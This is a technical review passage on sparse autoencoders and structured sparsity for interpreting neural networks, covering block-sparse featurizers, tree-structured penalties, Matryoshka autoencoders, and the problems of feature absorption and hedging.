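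Fel and colleagues measured how many dimensions a typical concept uses in DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They used the stable rank of each block's codes, which is close to 1 if the block varies mainly along one direction and approaches the block's size if it varies equally along all of them. The average, which they describe as covering 32,000 concepts, levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

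That conclusion depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. The appendix also reports effective rank, which counts them more fully. By this measure, the Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 60% to 66% of their 16 dimensions, or roughly ten, while the Group Lasso blocks used about 17%, or fewer than three. "Two to four" is therefore a fair count of the dominant directions in a block, but not of all the directions it uses.

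Some blocks correspond to physical properties. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and searched for blocks whose contributions varied with the light. One block tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another tracked the extent of its shadow, across all twelve 3D models. In the image generator SDXL, they found a block for pretzels, and moving to different points inside it produced pretzels of different shapes. They present the generated images as examples and do not score them.

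A single block also detected ImageNet categories better than a single latent. However, the detector could use labelled images to choose the best direction within the block, whereas a latent has only one direction.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its comparison with SAEs is better controlled than most, because the SAEs are the same Vanilla BSF with blocks of size one, trained on the same 52 million activations. Blocks with 16 dimensions had a mean stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

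The steering results are mixed. The task was to make the robot reach for a different object from the one it had been told to pick up, by editing as few features as possible. The table gives the average number of features edited and the effect of those edits on new scenes, as a share of the effect of replacing the activations outright.

| Where the edit applies | Three-dimensional blocks | Ordinary latents |
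|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.15 blocks, 83.8% | 3.50 latents, 81.9% |
| The camera image | 20.40 blocks, 84.6% | 36.25 latents, 97.3% |
| The token that produces the movement | 1.00 block, 99.7% | 1.00 latent, 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits in the first two cases but did worse on the image. Because each block has three coordinates, the edits to the noun changed about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with latents. Blocks give a person fewer things to inspect, but they do not make the intervention smaller.

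### Counting bits

Reconstruction error cannot settle how large a block should be, because it improves whenever the dictionary gets more blocks, more active blocks or more dimensions per block. Fel and colleagues therefore ask how many bits it would take to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The best dictionary is the one with the shortest description. With $G$ blocks, $k$ of them active, the length is

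$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{L(D)}{N}$$

The first term is the description length for specifying which blocks are active. $L(z)$ is the description length of the values inside those blocks, $L(r)$ is that of the reconstruction error, and $L(D)$ is that of the dictionary, spread over $N$ tokens.

The dimensions of SASA on GPT-2 show why grouping can save bits. There are about $2^{179}$ ways to choose 20 groups out of 4,096, so naming the active groups takes about 179 bits. Naming 120 separate atoms out of 24,576 takes about 1,089 bits. Both codes must also transmit 120 values. The ungrouped code can use any 120 atoms, so it can usually fit the activation more closely. The grouped code is shorter overall if encoding its values and larger residual takes fewer than 910 extra bits.

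To decide how much accuracy is enough, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until about 20% of the variance was lost, but depth estimation suffered after a loss of about 10%. At the 20% level, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions for the Grassmannian design, and these were shorter than the one-dimensional description at every dictionary size and sparsity. For the Vanilla design, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did as well as larger blocks. Description length changes little around the best block size, and Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the effect more than any particular size.

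These results do not directly test the saving in the GPT-2 example. Along each curve, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed while the block dimension increases. A one-dimensional dictionary therefore needs as many bits to name its active units as a three-dimensional one, but has only a third as many atoms. The reduction in length must come from a smaller residual. A comparison with the same total number of atoms and of active latents would show whether the bits saved on labels outweigh the loss of flexibility.

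### Do blocks suit language?

Fel and colleagues experiment only on models of images, and they write that block sparsity is unlikely to be right everywhere. They suspect that applying it directly to language or video would be the same kind of mistake as applying an ordinary SAE to curved visual concepts. They argue that where concepts are hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time, the units of the dictionary should have a matching structure.

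SASA's results on GPT-2 fit this doubt reasonably well. Weekdays and months are small families of features with a regular shape, and a group of six or eight atoms can represent them. "Starts with S" has far too many child features for a group that size, and SASA's advantage on it depends on the sparsity, the dictionary size and the choice of measure.

Group sparsity had a related drawback in tests on synthetic data. With four groups of eight atoms active per input, SASA explained 83.0% of the variance of 16-dimensional features, compared with 47.1% for TopK with the same 32 active latents. But for one-dimensional features, SASA explained 91.6% and TopK 99.6%. Large groups would waste much of their capacity if most concepts in a language model are single directions, but nobody has measured what proportion are.

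### Concepts that split between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram found that grouping atoms often fails to keep a multidimensional concept in one unit, even under favourable conditions. They trained ten Grassmannian BSFs, differing only in their random seed, on synthetic data much like that of Fel and colleagues. The data had 128 features, four per input. Each model had 256 three-dimensional blocks and could activate four per input, so every feature could have had its own block.

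Reaching an $R^2$ of 0.8 took one block, two blocks or more than eight, depending on the feature and the run. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fitted in one block, while other shapes, such as Swiss rolls, split across blocks in some runs but not others. Every feature fitted in a single block in at least one of the ten runs.

The splits persisted with 128 blocks, the same as the number of features, so spare capacity is not the cause. They also persisted with 512 blocks. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split. Whether features occurred independently or together made no difference.

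When a feature splits between two blocks, they usually take nearly perpendicular directions, so each captures a flattened version of the whole feature and their sum restores it. The atoms of an ordinary SAE instead take different regions of the feature's shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the third pass through the data. Their subspaces grew more alike for a while, probably because both were learning the feature's strongest directions, and then became less alike.

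They tentatively suggest that the pairs form because a block learns only from inputs on which it fires. Two blocks that have both settled on a feature differ slightly, and training reinforces those differences until each covers variation that the other misses, so removing either would raise the loss. The pairing is still puzzling because two perpendicular halves reconstruct an input best when both are active, yet the limit of four blocks for four features discourages that, and the pairs fired together only somewhat more often than expected by chance. The authors say they do not fully understand why the pairs form.

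The finding is consistent with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that the best solution for a single feature uses one group, because the proof concerns the global optimum of an objective with a rank penalty. These blocks had no such penalty, and the splits arose during training. But SASA may have a similar problem. In the 24,576-atom dictionary with 240 active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi measured a full family absorption of only 0.8% and a mean of 45.7%. The main groups were almost always active, but other groups supplied much of the family's direction.

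Splitting also appears in real vision models. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, they found most of the features they examined split among several blocks. They had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see a clear effect on the model. They give no figures, but their finding suggests that selected examples such as the curve block may not be typical. Blocks can also mix separate concepts. Chang and Krutsylo report that blocks trained with labelled objects had more coherent meanings across images than those from the other methods they compared.

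### Tournament Top-K

If split blocks come from a competition that neither side wins, one remedy is to force a winner. Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which replaces ordinary TopK after about 16 passes through the data. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Rank the blocks by the length of their codes and accept the longest.
2. Take the next block and compare it with those already accepted, using a score for how far the directions they actually use overlap.
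3. If the overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, skip the new block and record a win for the accepted one. Otherwise, accept the new block.
4. Stop when $k$ blocks have been accepted.
5. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other from then on.

The rule needs two thresholds because early overlap is ambiguous. Many pairs overlap at first and then settle on different features, and only about a third of the pairs above 0.1 are true splits. A temporary exclusion does little harm to blocks that will separate anyway. But if two blocks share one feature, each is selected on some inputs and has to reconstruct the feature without the other. Both therefore learn more of it, their overlap rises past 0.5, and the rule can then remove one permanently.

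On the synthetic data with correlated features, Tournament Top-K raised the proportion of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. This result is reported only for synthetic data, where every feature has a randomly chosen orientation and high overlap is good evidence of a split. In a real model, related concepts may share directions. A rule that excludes overlapping blocks could suppress a specific concept whenever a more general one is active, creating the kind of gap the method is meant to remove.

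### Blocks of different sizes

Three-dimensional blocks are too large for a concept that needs only one direction, which is one reason unrelated concepts end up sharing a block. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a dictionary with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks, hoping that each feature would be learned by a block of the right size. They tested plain TopK, the version that divides by the square root of the block size, a version that subtracts a fixed amount for each dimension, and JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active blocks. None of these selection rules matched features to blocks of the right size.

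They calculated that the mixed dictionary would have a lower loss than a uniform one if every feature were in a suitable block. But each feature settles into a block early in training, and gradient descent doesn't move it to a better one because doing so would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

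## Tree-structured penalties: a child feature that needs its parent

A group norm treats the members of a group as equals, so it cannot express that every golden retriever is a dog while many dogs are not golden retrievers. A tree norm can. It puts each latent at a node of a tree, or of several separate trees (a forest), and gives every node a group made up of that node and everything below it. The penalty is a weighted sum of the sizes of these groups:

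$$\Omega(z) = \sum_j w_j \lVert z_{D(j)} \rVert$$

Here $D(j)$ is node $j$ and all its descendants, and $w_j$ is a positive weight. The size of a group is either its Euclidean length or the largest absolute value in it. In a tree that runs from "animal" to "dog" to "golden retriever", the penalty includes the "golden retriever" latent in three groups, the "dog" latent in two and the "animal" latent in one.

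The idea comes from regression. Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, wanted an interaction between two variables to enter a model only after the variables themselves. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, made the penalty fast to apply and used it to learn dictionaries.

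### Why the parent comes on first

For one parent and one child with unit weights, the penalty is

$$\lVert (z_p, z_c) \rVert_2 + |z_c|$$

When the child's latent is already nonzero, moving the parent's latent from zero to a tiny value $\varepsilon$ raises the first term by only about $\varepsilon^2/(2|z_c|)$, which is negligible next to $\varepsilon$. Zhao and colleagues prove the general version of this. Once a descendant is active, a small movement of its ancestor away from zero barely increases the penalty, so the ancestor will almost surely become nonzero if that reduces the error at all. Moving the child away from zero always adds a proportional amount to the penalty through its own term $|z_c|$.

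The active latents therefore form a connected piece of the tree that includes the root. "Golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" and "animal" are also active, but "dog" can be active without any of its breeds.

Jenatton and colleagues also describe a simpler penalty, which counts the groups that contain at least one active latent. The count is three when only "golden retriever" is active and still three when all three latents are, so adding the ancestors does not increase the penalty. This count is hard to optimise in general, and the norm is a convex substitute for it.

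### One pass from the leaves to the root

Groups in a tree overlap, and overlapping groups normally require an iterative method to compute the proximal operator (the step that shrinks a provisional code). Jenatton and colleagues proved that one pass is enough for a tree if it processes every child before its parent. At each node, the pass shrinks the node's whole group by the ordinary group rule.

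Take a provisional code with 1 for the parent and 0.5 for the child, and a threshold of 0.3:

1. The child's own group contains only the child, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2.
2. The parent's group is now $(1, 0.2)$, with a length of 1.02. Subtracting 0.3 from the length multiplies both latents by 0.71 and gives $(0.71, 0.14)$.

The order matters. Starting at the root would give $(0.73, 0.07)$, which does not minimise the objective.

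| Provisional (parent, child) | After $\ell_1$ | After tree norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.71, 0.14) |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) |
| (0.1, 1) | (0, 0.7) | (0.06, 0.40) |
| (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0) |

In the last two rows, the $\ell_1$ operator leaves the child active without its parent. The tree operator either keeps both or removes both.

The computation takes on the order of $pd$ operations for a tree of depth $d$, because each of the $p$ latents belongs to at most as many groups as the tree has levels. With Euclidean lengths, Jenatton and colleagues reduce this to the order of $p$ by computing the scaling factors on the way up the tree and applying them on the way down. An image with 262,144 coefficients took about 0.013 seconds on one processor core. Unstructured shrinkage was seven to eight times faster, but both times grow in proportion to the number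 of coefficients. The one-pass result holds for Euclidean lengths and largest absolute values but fails for the norms in between.

### An active parent can still be nearly silent

In the third row of the table, the parent is active at only 0.06, so a detector with any sensible cut-off would miss it. The tree norm meets only the first of two requirements that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes. The first is that an active child implies an active parent, which the paper calls a standard assumption of hierarchical sparse coding. The second is that the parent should be at least as active as the child.

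A code can obey the tree rule and still show absorption. In the two-feature example, the absorbed dictionary has the atoms $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. If the merged atom is placed below $p$ in the tree and $\lambda = 0.05$, the best code for $p+c$ sets the parent's latent to 0.13, compared with 0.95 on $p$ alone. The penalty shrinks the merged latent, which leaves a small residual, and the parent's latent picks up part of it. This small value satisfies the rule, but the parent is almost as inactive as before. Any protection against absorption therefore has to come from the size of the penalty, which can steer training towards other atoms.

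Requiring latents to be nonnegative weakens even the rule that a child needs its parent. Jenatton and colleagues point out that this constraint can set a parent to zero while leaving its child active. For instance, if the provisional code is $(-0.1, 1)$, with the parent first, the parent becomes 0 and the child 0.4. Sparse autoencoders with a ReLU have the same constraint.

### The two-feature example again

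I calculated the penalty values below directly from the definition of the norm; none come from a published experiment. They assume exact reconstruction, unit-length atoms and a weight of 1 on every group. As before, some inputs are $p$ and others are $p+c$.

| Arrangement | Cost of $p$ | Cost of $p+c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ at the root, $c$ below it (faithful) | 1 | $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$ |
| $p$ at the root, $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ below it | 1 | $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ |
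| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ at separate roots | 1 | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |
| $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ at the root, $p$ below it | 2 | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |

In the first two rows, the faithful code has a lower penalty than the absorbed one, whereas the $\ell_1$ norm was 2 for the faithful code and 1.41 for the absorbed one. The merged latent has a value of $\sqrt2$, and in the child's position it adds that amount to the penalty twice, once in its own group and once in its parent's. The faithful code also adds $\sqrt2$ in the parent's group, but only 1 in the child's. A plain group norm could at best give the two codes equal penalties.

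However, this comparison covers only full absorption. The child's atom can also tilt partway towards $p$, and even a slight tilt lowers the penalty. The penalty is lowest when the atom's cosine similarity with $p$ is 0.30. The code for $p+c$ is then about $(0.69, 1.05)$, and its penalty is 2.30, compared with 2.41 for the faithful code. The parent's latent falls to 69% of its usual value when the child is present, so a threshold at half the usual value would still detect the parent. In this example, the tree norm makes absorption mild but does not eliminate it.

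Measuring groups by their largest absolute value protects better when the child is strong. The faithful code then has a penalty of 2, and any tilt of the child atom raises it. But if the child has half the parent's strength, the faithful code for $p+c/2$ has a penalty of 1.5, and using a child atom with a cosine of 0.6 to $p$ lowers the penalty to 1.25 and the parent's latent to 0.63. While the parent's latent is the larger of the two, shifting some of its weight to the child lowers the maximum by more than it raises the child's own term.

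### Ways round the penalty

The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. If the merged atom can have a root of its own, its penalty is 1.41, and the tree norm favors absorption as clearly as $\ell_1$ did. The norm discourages a merged atom only in the child's position, so training can leave that position empty and put the merged atom in an idle latent elsewhere. Wide autoencoders often have many idle latents.

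Increasing the weight on roots does not help. If every root has weight $r$ and the child has weight $w$, the faithful code has penalty $r\sqrt2 + w$ and the merged atom at its own root has penalty $r\sqrt2$. The faithful code's penalty is larger by $w$ for any $r$. Using a single tree does not help either, because the merged atom can take a free node beside $p$ under the common root. Both codes then have the same penalty at the root, and the faithful code's penalty below it is still larger by $w$.

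The fourth row turns the tree upside down, with the merged atom as the parent and the general concept as its child. On $p+c$ this costs 1.41. On $p$ alone it costs 2, because $p$ is now in two groups. If the child accompanies the parent with probability $q$, the average costs are

$$\underbrace{2 - 2q + \sqrt2\,q}_{\text{inverted}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{1 + \sqrt2\,q}_{\text{faithful}}$$

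The inverted tree has a lower penalty than the faithful tree whenever $q$ exceeds one half. At $q = 0.8$, the penalty is 1.53 for the inverted tree and 2.13 for the faithful one. Changing the weight of the lower node does not move this threshold, because that weight applies to $p$ in one arrangement and to $c$ in the other. Inversion is therefore a risk for concepts with one dominant subtype, but not for "starts with S", since "short" accounts for only a small share of S-words.

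The parent's position in the tree also matters. The sparse group lasso, a common two-level penalty, adds an $\ell_1$ term to the group norm. It is a tree norm in which each group is a node with no atom of its own, and all the atoms are leaves. If $p$ and $c$ are both leaves, the penalty for $p+c$ is $\sqrt2 + 2 = 3.41$ with the faithful code and 2.83 with the absorbed code. The absorbed code again has the lower penalty, because the tree makes the general concept a sibling of the specific one.

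### What has to be fixed in advance

The tree norm can therefore favour the faithful dictionary only if the tree puts the general concept above the specific one. When the more specific concept is the more common case, something other than the norm must keep the concepts in those positions. There must also be no unused root, or unused place beside the parent, where a merged atom would incur a smaller penalty. In a full dictionary, putting a merged atom in such a place displaces another concept. How strongly this discourages absorption depends on how much that concept would have contributed to the reconstruction.

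In the two-feature example, tripling the weight on the child's own group keeps the parent's latent at 0.83 on $p+c$ instead of 0.69. But it also triples the reduction in penalty from moving a merged atom to a free root, and it shrinks genuine child latents more.

In a deep tree, the penalty shrinks specific features heavily even when all the weights are equal. Yan and Bien (2015), in *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling*, studied a chain in which each node has one child. The penalty shrinks a node at depth 50 fifty times and the root only once. For a signal whose true coefficients are all equal along the active part of the chain, they prove that the difference in shrinkage between two nodes grows at least exponentially with the distance between them. A faithful "golden retriever" latent far down a tree could therefore shrink to zero while "animal" hardly changed.

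One remedy for the tree norm's excessive shrinkage is to give deeper members of each group smaller weights. Yan and Bien prefer another norm that produces the same supports. It gives each node a group containing the node and its ancestors, and writes the code as a sum of pieces that each lie in one group. The penalty is the smallest possible weighted sum of the pieces' norms. This shrinks all depths by comparable amounts, but in the two-feature example it no longer penalizes absorption more than the faithful code. With the usual weights of 1 for the parent's group and $\sqrt2$ for the pair, the faithful code and the code with a merged atom in the child's position both have a penalty of 2. The tree norm gives the faithful code a lower penalty because it penalizes the child twice, which also causes the excessive shrinkage.

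Zhao and colleagues found a related limit in simulated regressions with ten variables, 45 interactions and a known correct hierarchy. With no true interactions, the model error was 3.37 under $\ell_1$ and 1.48 under the Euclidean version of the penalty. With very strong interactions, the error was 11.5 under $\ell_1$, 12.0 under the Euclidean version and 26.1 under the version that uses largest absolute values. They explain that such a penalty assumes that effects lower in the hierarchy are smaller. This assumption may not hold in language models. In the case Chanin and colleagues examined, the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the latent for its first letter.

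### Trees of image patches

The early experiments asked whether a tree improves reconstruction and what hierarchy it produces. None of them measured absorption.

Jenatton and colleagues first used a fixed dictionary of wavelets, which are patterns of light and dark at different scales. Wavelets form a natural tree because each coarse pattern covers the same area as four finer ones. The researchers added noise to 12 standard test images and removed it with each of five penalties. The table shows the average image quality for four of the penalties, using one wavelet family and a medium noise level. Quality is measured in decibels, and one extra decibel means about 20% less squared error.

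| Penalty | Without tree | With tree |
|---|---|---|
| Count of active coefficients or groups | 24.44 | 25.27 |
| Norm ($\ell_1$, or tree norm with Euclidean lengths) | 25.30 | 26.41 |

The tree norm with largest absolute values reached 26.14. The tree helped both kinds of penalty, and the norm did better than the count. Structured norms are rarely compared directly with the discrete rules they replace, and in this case the norm's shrinkage helped. It may not help in autoencoders, because shrinkage suppresses noise, which is the aim in this task, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce its input. Jenatton and colleagues also warn that the ranking of convex and nonconvex methods might change in other settings.

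They then learned the atoms as well. They took 100,000 8-by-8-pixel patches from photographs, trained dictionaries on half of them, and reconstructed the others after deleting between 50% and 90% of the pixels. They tried 21 tree shapes with three or four levels and up to 401 atoms, and used separate patches to choose among them. They measured each group by its largest absolute value and weighted the groups equally. Compared with an ordinary sparse dictionary, the tree lowered the squared error by 3.6% with half the pixels missing and by 8.6% with 90% missing. The gain was largest when the fewest pixels remained, as one would expect of a useful prior.

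A deeper tree, with five levels and 151 atoms, was trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It learned smooth patterns near the root and fine detail near the leaves, without anyone assigning patterns to positions. Mairal and colleagues add that children often looked like sharper versions of their parents, with small variations.

A tidy tree of learned atoms is weaker evidence of a real hierarchy than it appears. Jenatton and colleagues chose the tree's shape in advance, and they note that learned atoms have to fit whatever structure the penalty imposes. Mairal and colleagues arranged atoms on a grid instead and got an equally orderly result. The tree therefore shows that the penalty works as intended, but not whether the data are organised that way.

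The resemblance between parent and child also has two possible explanations. Sharp edges may simply be refinements of blurred ones, or the child may have partially absorbed the parent, which would tilt the child atom toward the parent's direction. The calculation for weak children shows that this version of the norm can reward such a tilt. Checking whether the parent's latent falls when the child is active would help distinguish the two explanations.

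### Trees of topics and words

Text gave similar results. Jenatton and colleagues represented 1,714 papers from a machine learning conference by their word counts and learned a tree of 13 topics. Common function words gathered at the root, and subfields such as neuroscience and learning theory appeared lower down. The root topic is active in every document that uses any topic, so it has to hold vocabulary common to all of them. A single tree over a language model's features would have the same property, and its root would carry little information about any particular token. A forest avoids this problem, but merged atoms can then sit at the extra roots, where they don't need a parent.

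Tree-structured and ordinary sparse dictionaries performed about equally well at classifying posts from two internet newsgroups about religion and atheism, and a classifier using raw word counts beat both. Jenatton and colleagues saw the tree's benefit as making the topics easier to read.

Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2014) found larger gains with a forest in *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*. They described each of about 180,000 words by the words that occur near it in 370 million words of news, and compressed these statistics into sparse codes. Their smaller model had 52 latents in four trees of 13. Because every word uses the same forest, they expected the top nodes to capture contexts shared by many words and the lower nodes more specific ones.

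| Task, with 52 latents | Ordinary sparse coding | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (correlation with human ratings) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grammatical analogies | 11.8% | 24.4% |
| Analogies of meaning | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Sentence completion | 25.1% | 28.9% |

The forest beat ordinary sparse coding on every task, including when it had 520 latents in 40 trees. These tasks test whether the whole code places similar words near each other, so they provide little evidence about whether a particular node stands for a general concept and its children for narrower ones. The paper describes the method as still several steps from producing a dictionary of nested meanings. Binary trees did worse than the chosen tree shape in preliminary tests.

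### From a penalty to an encoder

All these methods solved an optimisation problem to find each code, or updated codes repeatedly during training. In *Learning Efficient Structured Sparse Models*, Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro (2012) instead used a neural network to compute the codes. Each layer applies the proximal operator of a two-level tree norm, then a learned linear step. They could train the network directly on reconstruction error plus the structured penalty while updating the dictionary. They describe the result as a sparse autoencoder with a sophisticated encoder and a simple linear decoder.

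Unlike a single ReLU layer, the encoder can correct an earlier estimate in later layers after another atom has explained part of the input, which helps when atoms overlap. But the two-level norm is the sparse group lasso, in which every atom is a leaf, so it cannot place a general concept above its subtypes. Recent hierarchical autoencoders for language models, such as the one by Cao and colleagues, assign parents to latents, mostly through selection rules and learned links instead of the tree norm.

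## Hierarchical autoencoders trained on language models

Recent hierarchical autoencoders mostly work in one of two ways. Some change how training measures reconstruction error, so that general concepts have to be useful without help from specific ones. Others add a gate that keeps a child latent at zero unless its parent is active.

### Reconstructing the input several times

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, takes the first approach. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose cut-off points $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the size of the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction error at every cut-off:

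$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The encoder computes the code once, and in the main experiments BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. Each partial reconstruction uses only the active latents that come before its cut-off. The first latents contribute to every reconstruction, while the last ones contribute only to the final one, so training tends to put common, general concepts early in the order.

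In the two-feature example, if the parent's latent comes first and a cut-off comes right after it, the faithful dictionary reconstructs $p$ from the input $p+c$ at that cut-off, leaving a squared error of 1. The error is 2 in the absorbed dictionary because the parent's latent is inactive on this input. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly at the final cut-off. Absorption therefore adds to the reconstruction error, which it does not do in an ordinary SAE.

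### How this resembles a nested-group penalty

If the full dictionary reconstructs $x$ exactly, whatever the first $m$ latents miss is what the later latents supply. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \Big\lVert \sum_{i>m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

If the atoms are orthonormal, each term is the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the code beyond position $m$. The groups of latents beyond each position are nested, so later latents belong to more groups. The tree norm's groups have the same pattern when the tree is a chain.

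The main difference is that the Matryoshka loss uses the squared length of each group, while a group norm penalty uses the length itself. The length has a sharp corner at zero, so penalizing it can set a whole group to exactly zero. The squared length is flat at zero, so penalizing it only shrinks the group, and the sparsity has to come from BatchTopK or a separate penalty. A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't assign parents to its latents, so a late latent can fire when every early latent is inactive, and nothing links a "golden retriever" latent to a "dog" latent more than to a "comma" latent.

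The protection against absorption can also fail. If the parent and child both lie between the same two cut-offs, the faithful and absorbed dictionaries have equal error at every cut-off, but the absorbed one still uses one fewer active latent. Drawing new cut-offs at random for each batch would remove the fixed boundaries. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, but fixed cut-offs scored slightly better. The order can also be reversed, as it could with the tree norm. If the child accompanies the parent in a share $q$ of cases, the average error at the first cut-off is $q$ with the parent first and $1-q$ with the merged atom first, so putting the merged atom first gives lower error when $q$ exceeds one half.

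### Absorption in Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues first trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of features, with one latent per feature. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and the atoms matched the true directions with only small errors.

The same difference appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as one that covered female words without these gaps.

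The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. With about 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss in reconstruction quality was small relative to the large drop in absorption. When more latents were active, the model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the others. Most of the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas the other designs' scores often got worse. The Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train.

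Matryoshka training has not reduced absorption in every experiment. Dalili and Mahdavi found more first-letter absorption in the Matryoshka SAE than in TopK on GPT-2 Small, while Cao and colleagues found that Matryoshka training clearly reduced absorption on the same model. Cao and colleagues used layer 5 and at most 80 active latents, whereas Dalili and Mahdavi used layer 7 and about 120. The two studies also scored absorption differently. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

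### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, raise the main objection to Matryoshka training. An autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features into the same latent, and the early levels of a Matryoshka SAE are prone to this because they are in effect very small autoencoders.

Suppose there is only one latent and the child accompanies the parent with probability $q$. Write the atom as $d = \cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$. The best code for an input $x$ is $x \cdot d$, so the best atom is the one with the largest average $(x \cdot d)^2$, which is

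$$(1-q)\cos^2\theta + q(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

This is largest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/(1-q)$. The angle is positive whenever $q > 0$, so the best atom then contains some of the child. At $q = 0.2$, the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's, and the average error is 0.153, compared with 0.20 for a pure parent atom. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder on data with this $q$, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

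Hedging and absorption have nearly opposite causes:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | reconstruction error |
| Dictionary | has latents for both features | has a latent for only one |
| Gets worse as the dictionary | widens | narrows |
| Encoder and decoder | differ | change together |
| Features must be | hierarchical | correlated |

A stronger $\ell_1$ penalty does not stop a latent from mixing a parent feature with its child, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure parent latent would. If two features are only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing, since the mixed latent also fires when the other feature occurs alone. If they are negatively correlated, the atom acquires a negative component of the other feature, and the penalty again has no effect. Adding a second latent removed the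 mixing in both of these cases, where the features were correlated but not parent and child.

To test for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old atoms had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents now represent. The test measures how far the old atoms moved within the space of the new ones, minus the movement expected for random directions. It uses atoms because absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its atom.

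On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent for CSS stylesheets took the largest component from an existing latent for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

The innermost level in the Gemma experiment of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where ordinary dictionaries hedge strongly. The absorption score would not detect this hedging. With $q = 0.2$, the hedged parent latent fires at 0.97 on $p$ and more strongly, at 1.20, on $p+c$, when the child is also present. It would pass the first-letter test, but steering the model with its atom would also add some of the child feature. If the two features are merely correlated, the latent will also respond weakly to the other feature on its own. Matryoshka training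 therefore reduces missed cases but makes the latents less precise.

Zhang and colleagues argue that hedging does not explain their results on parent and child atoms, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined nearly coincide (median cosine similarity 0.94). But hedging changes both directions together, so this check cannot rule it out.

### Rebalancing the levels

Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive one. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply the loss at each cut-off by a weight $\beta_m$, hoping that the two effects will cancel. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the last to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

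In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each weight to a fixed multiple of the next one out. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on three tests:

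- how well a few latents classify a concept,
- how many latents a first-letter concept is split across,
- whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact.

Absorption also remained low. However, larger multiples did better on a related test, which removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. Chanin and colleagues do not fully understand why the results differ, because the two removal tests should measure much the same thing.

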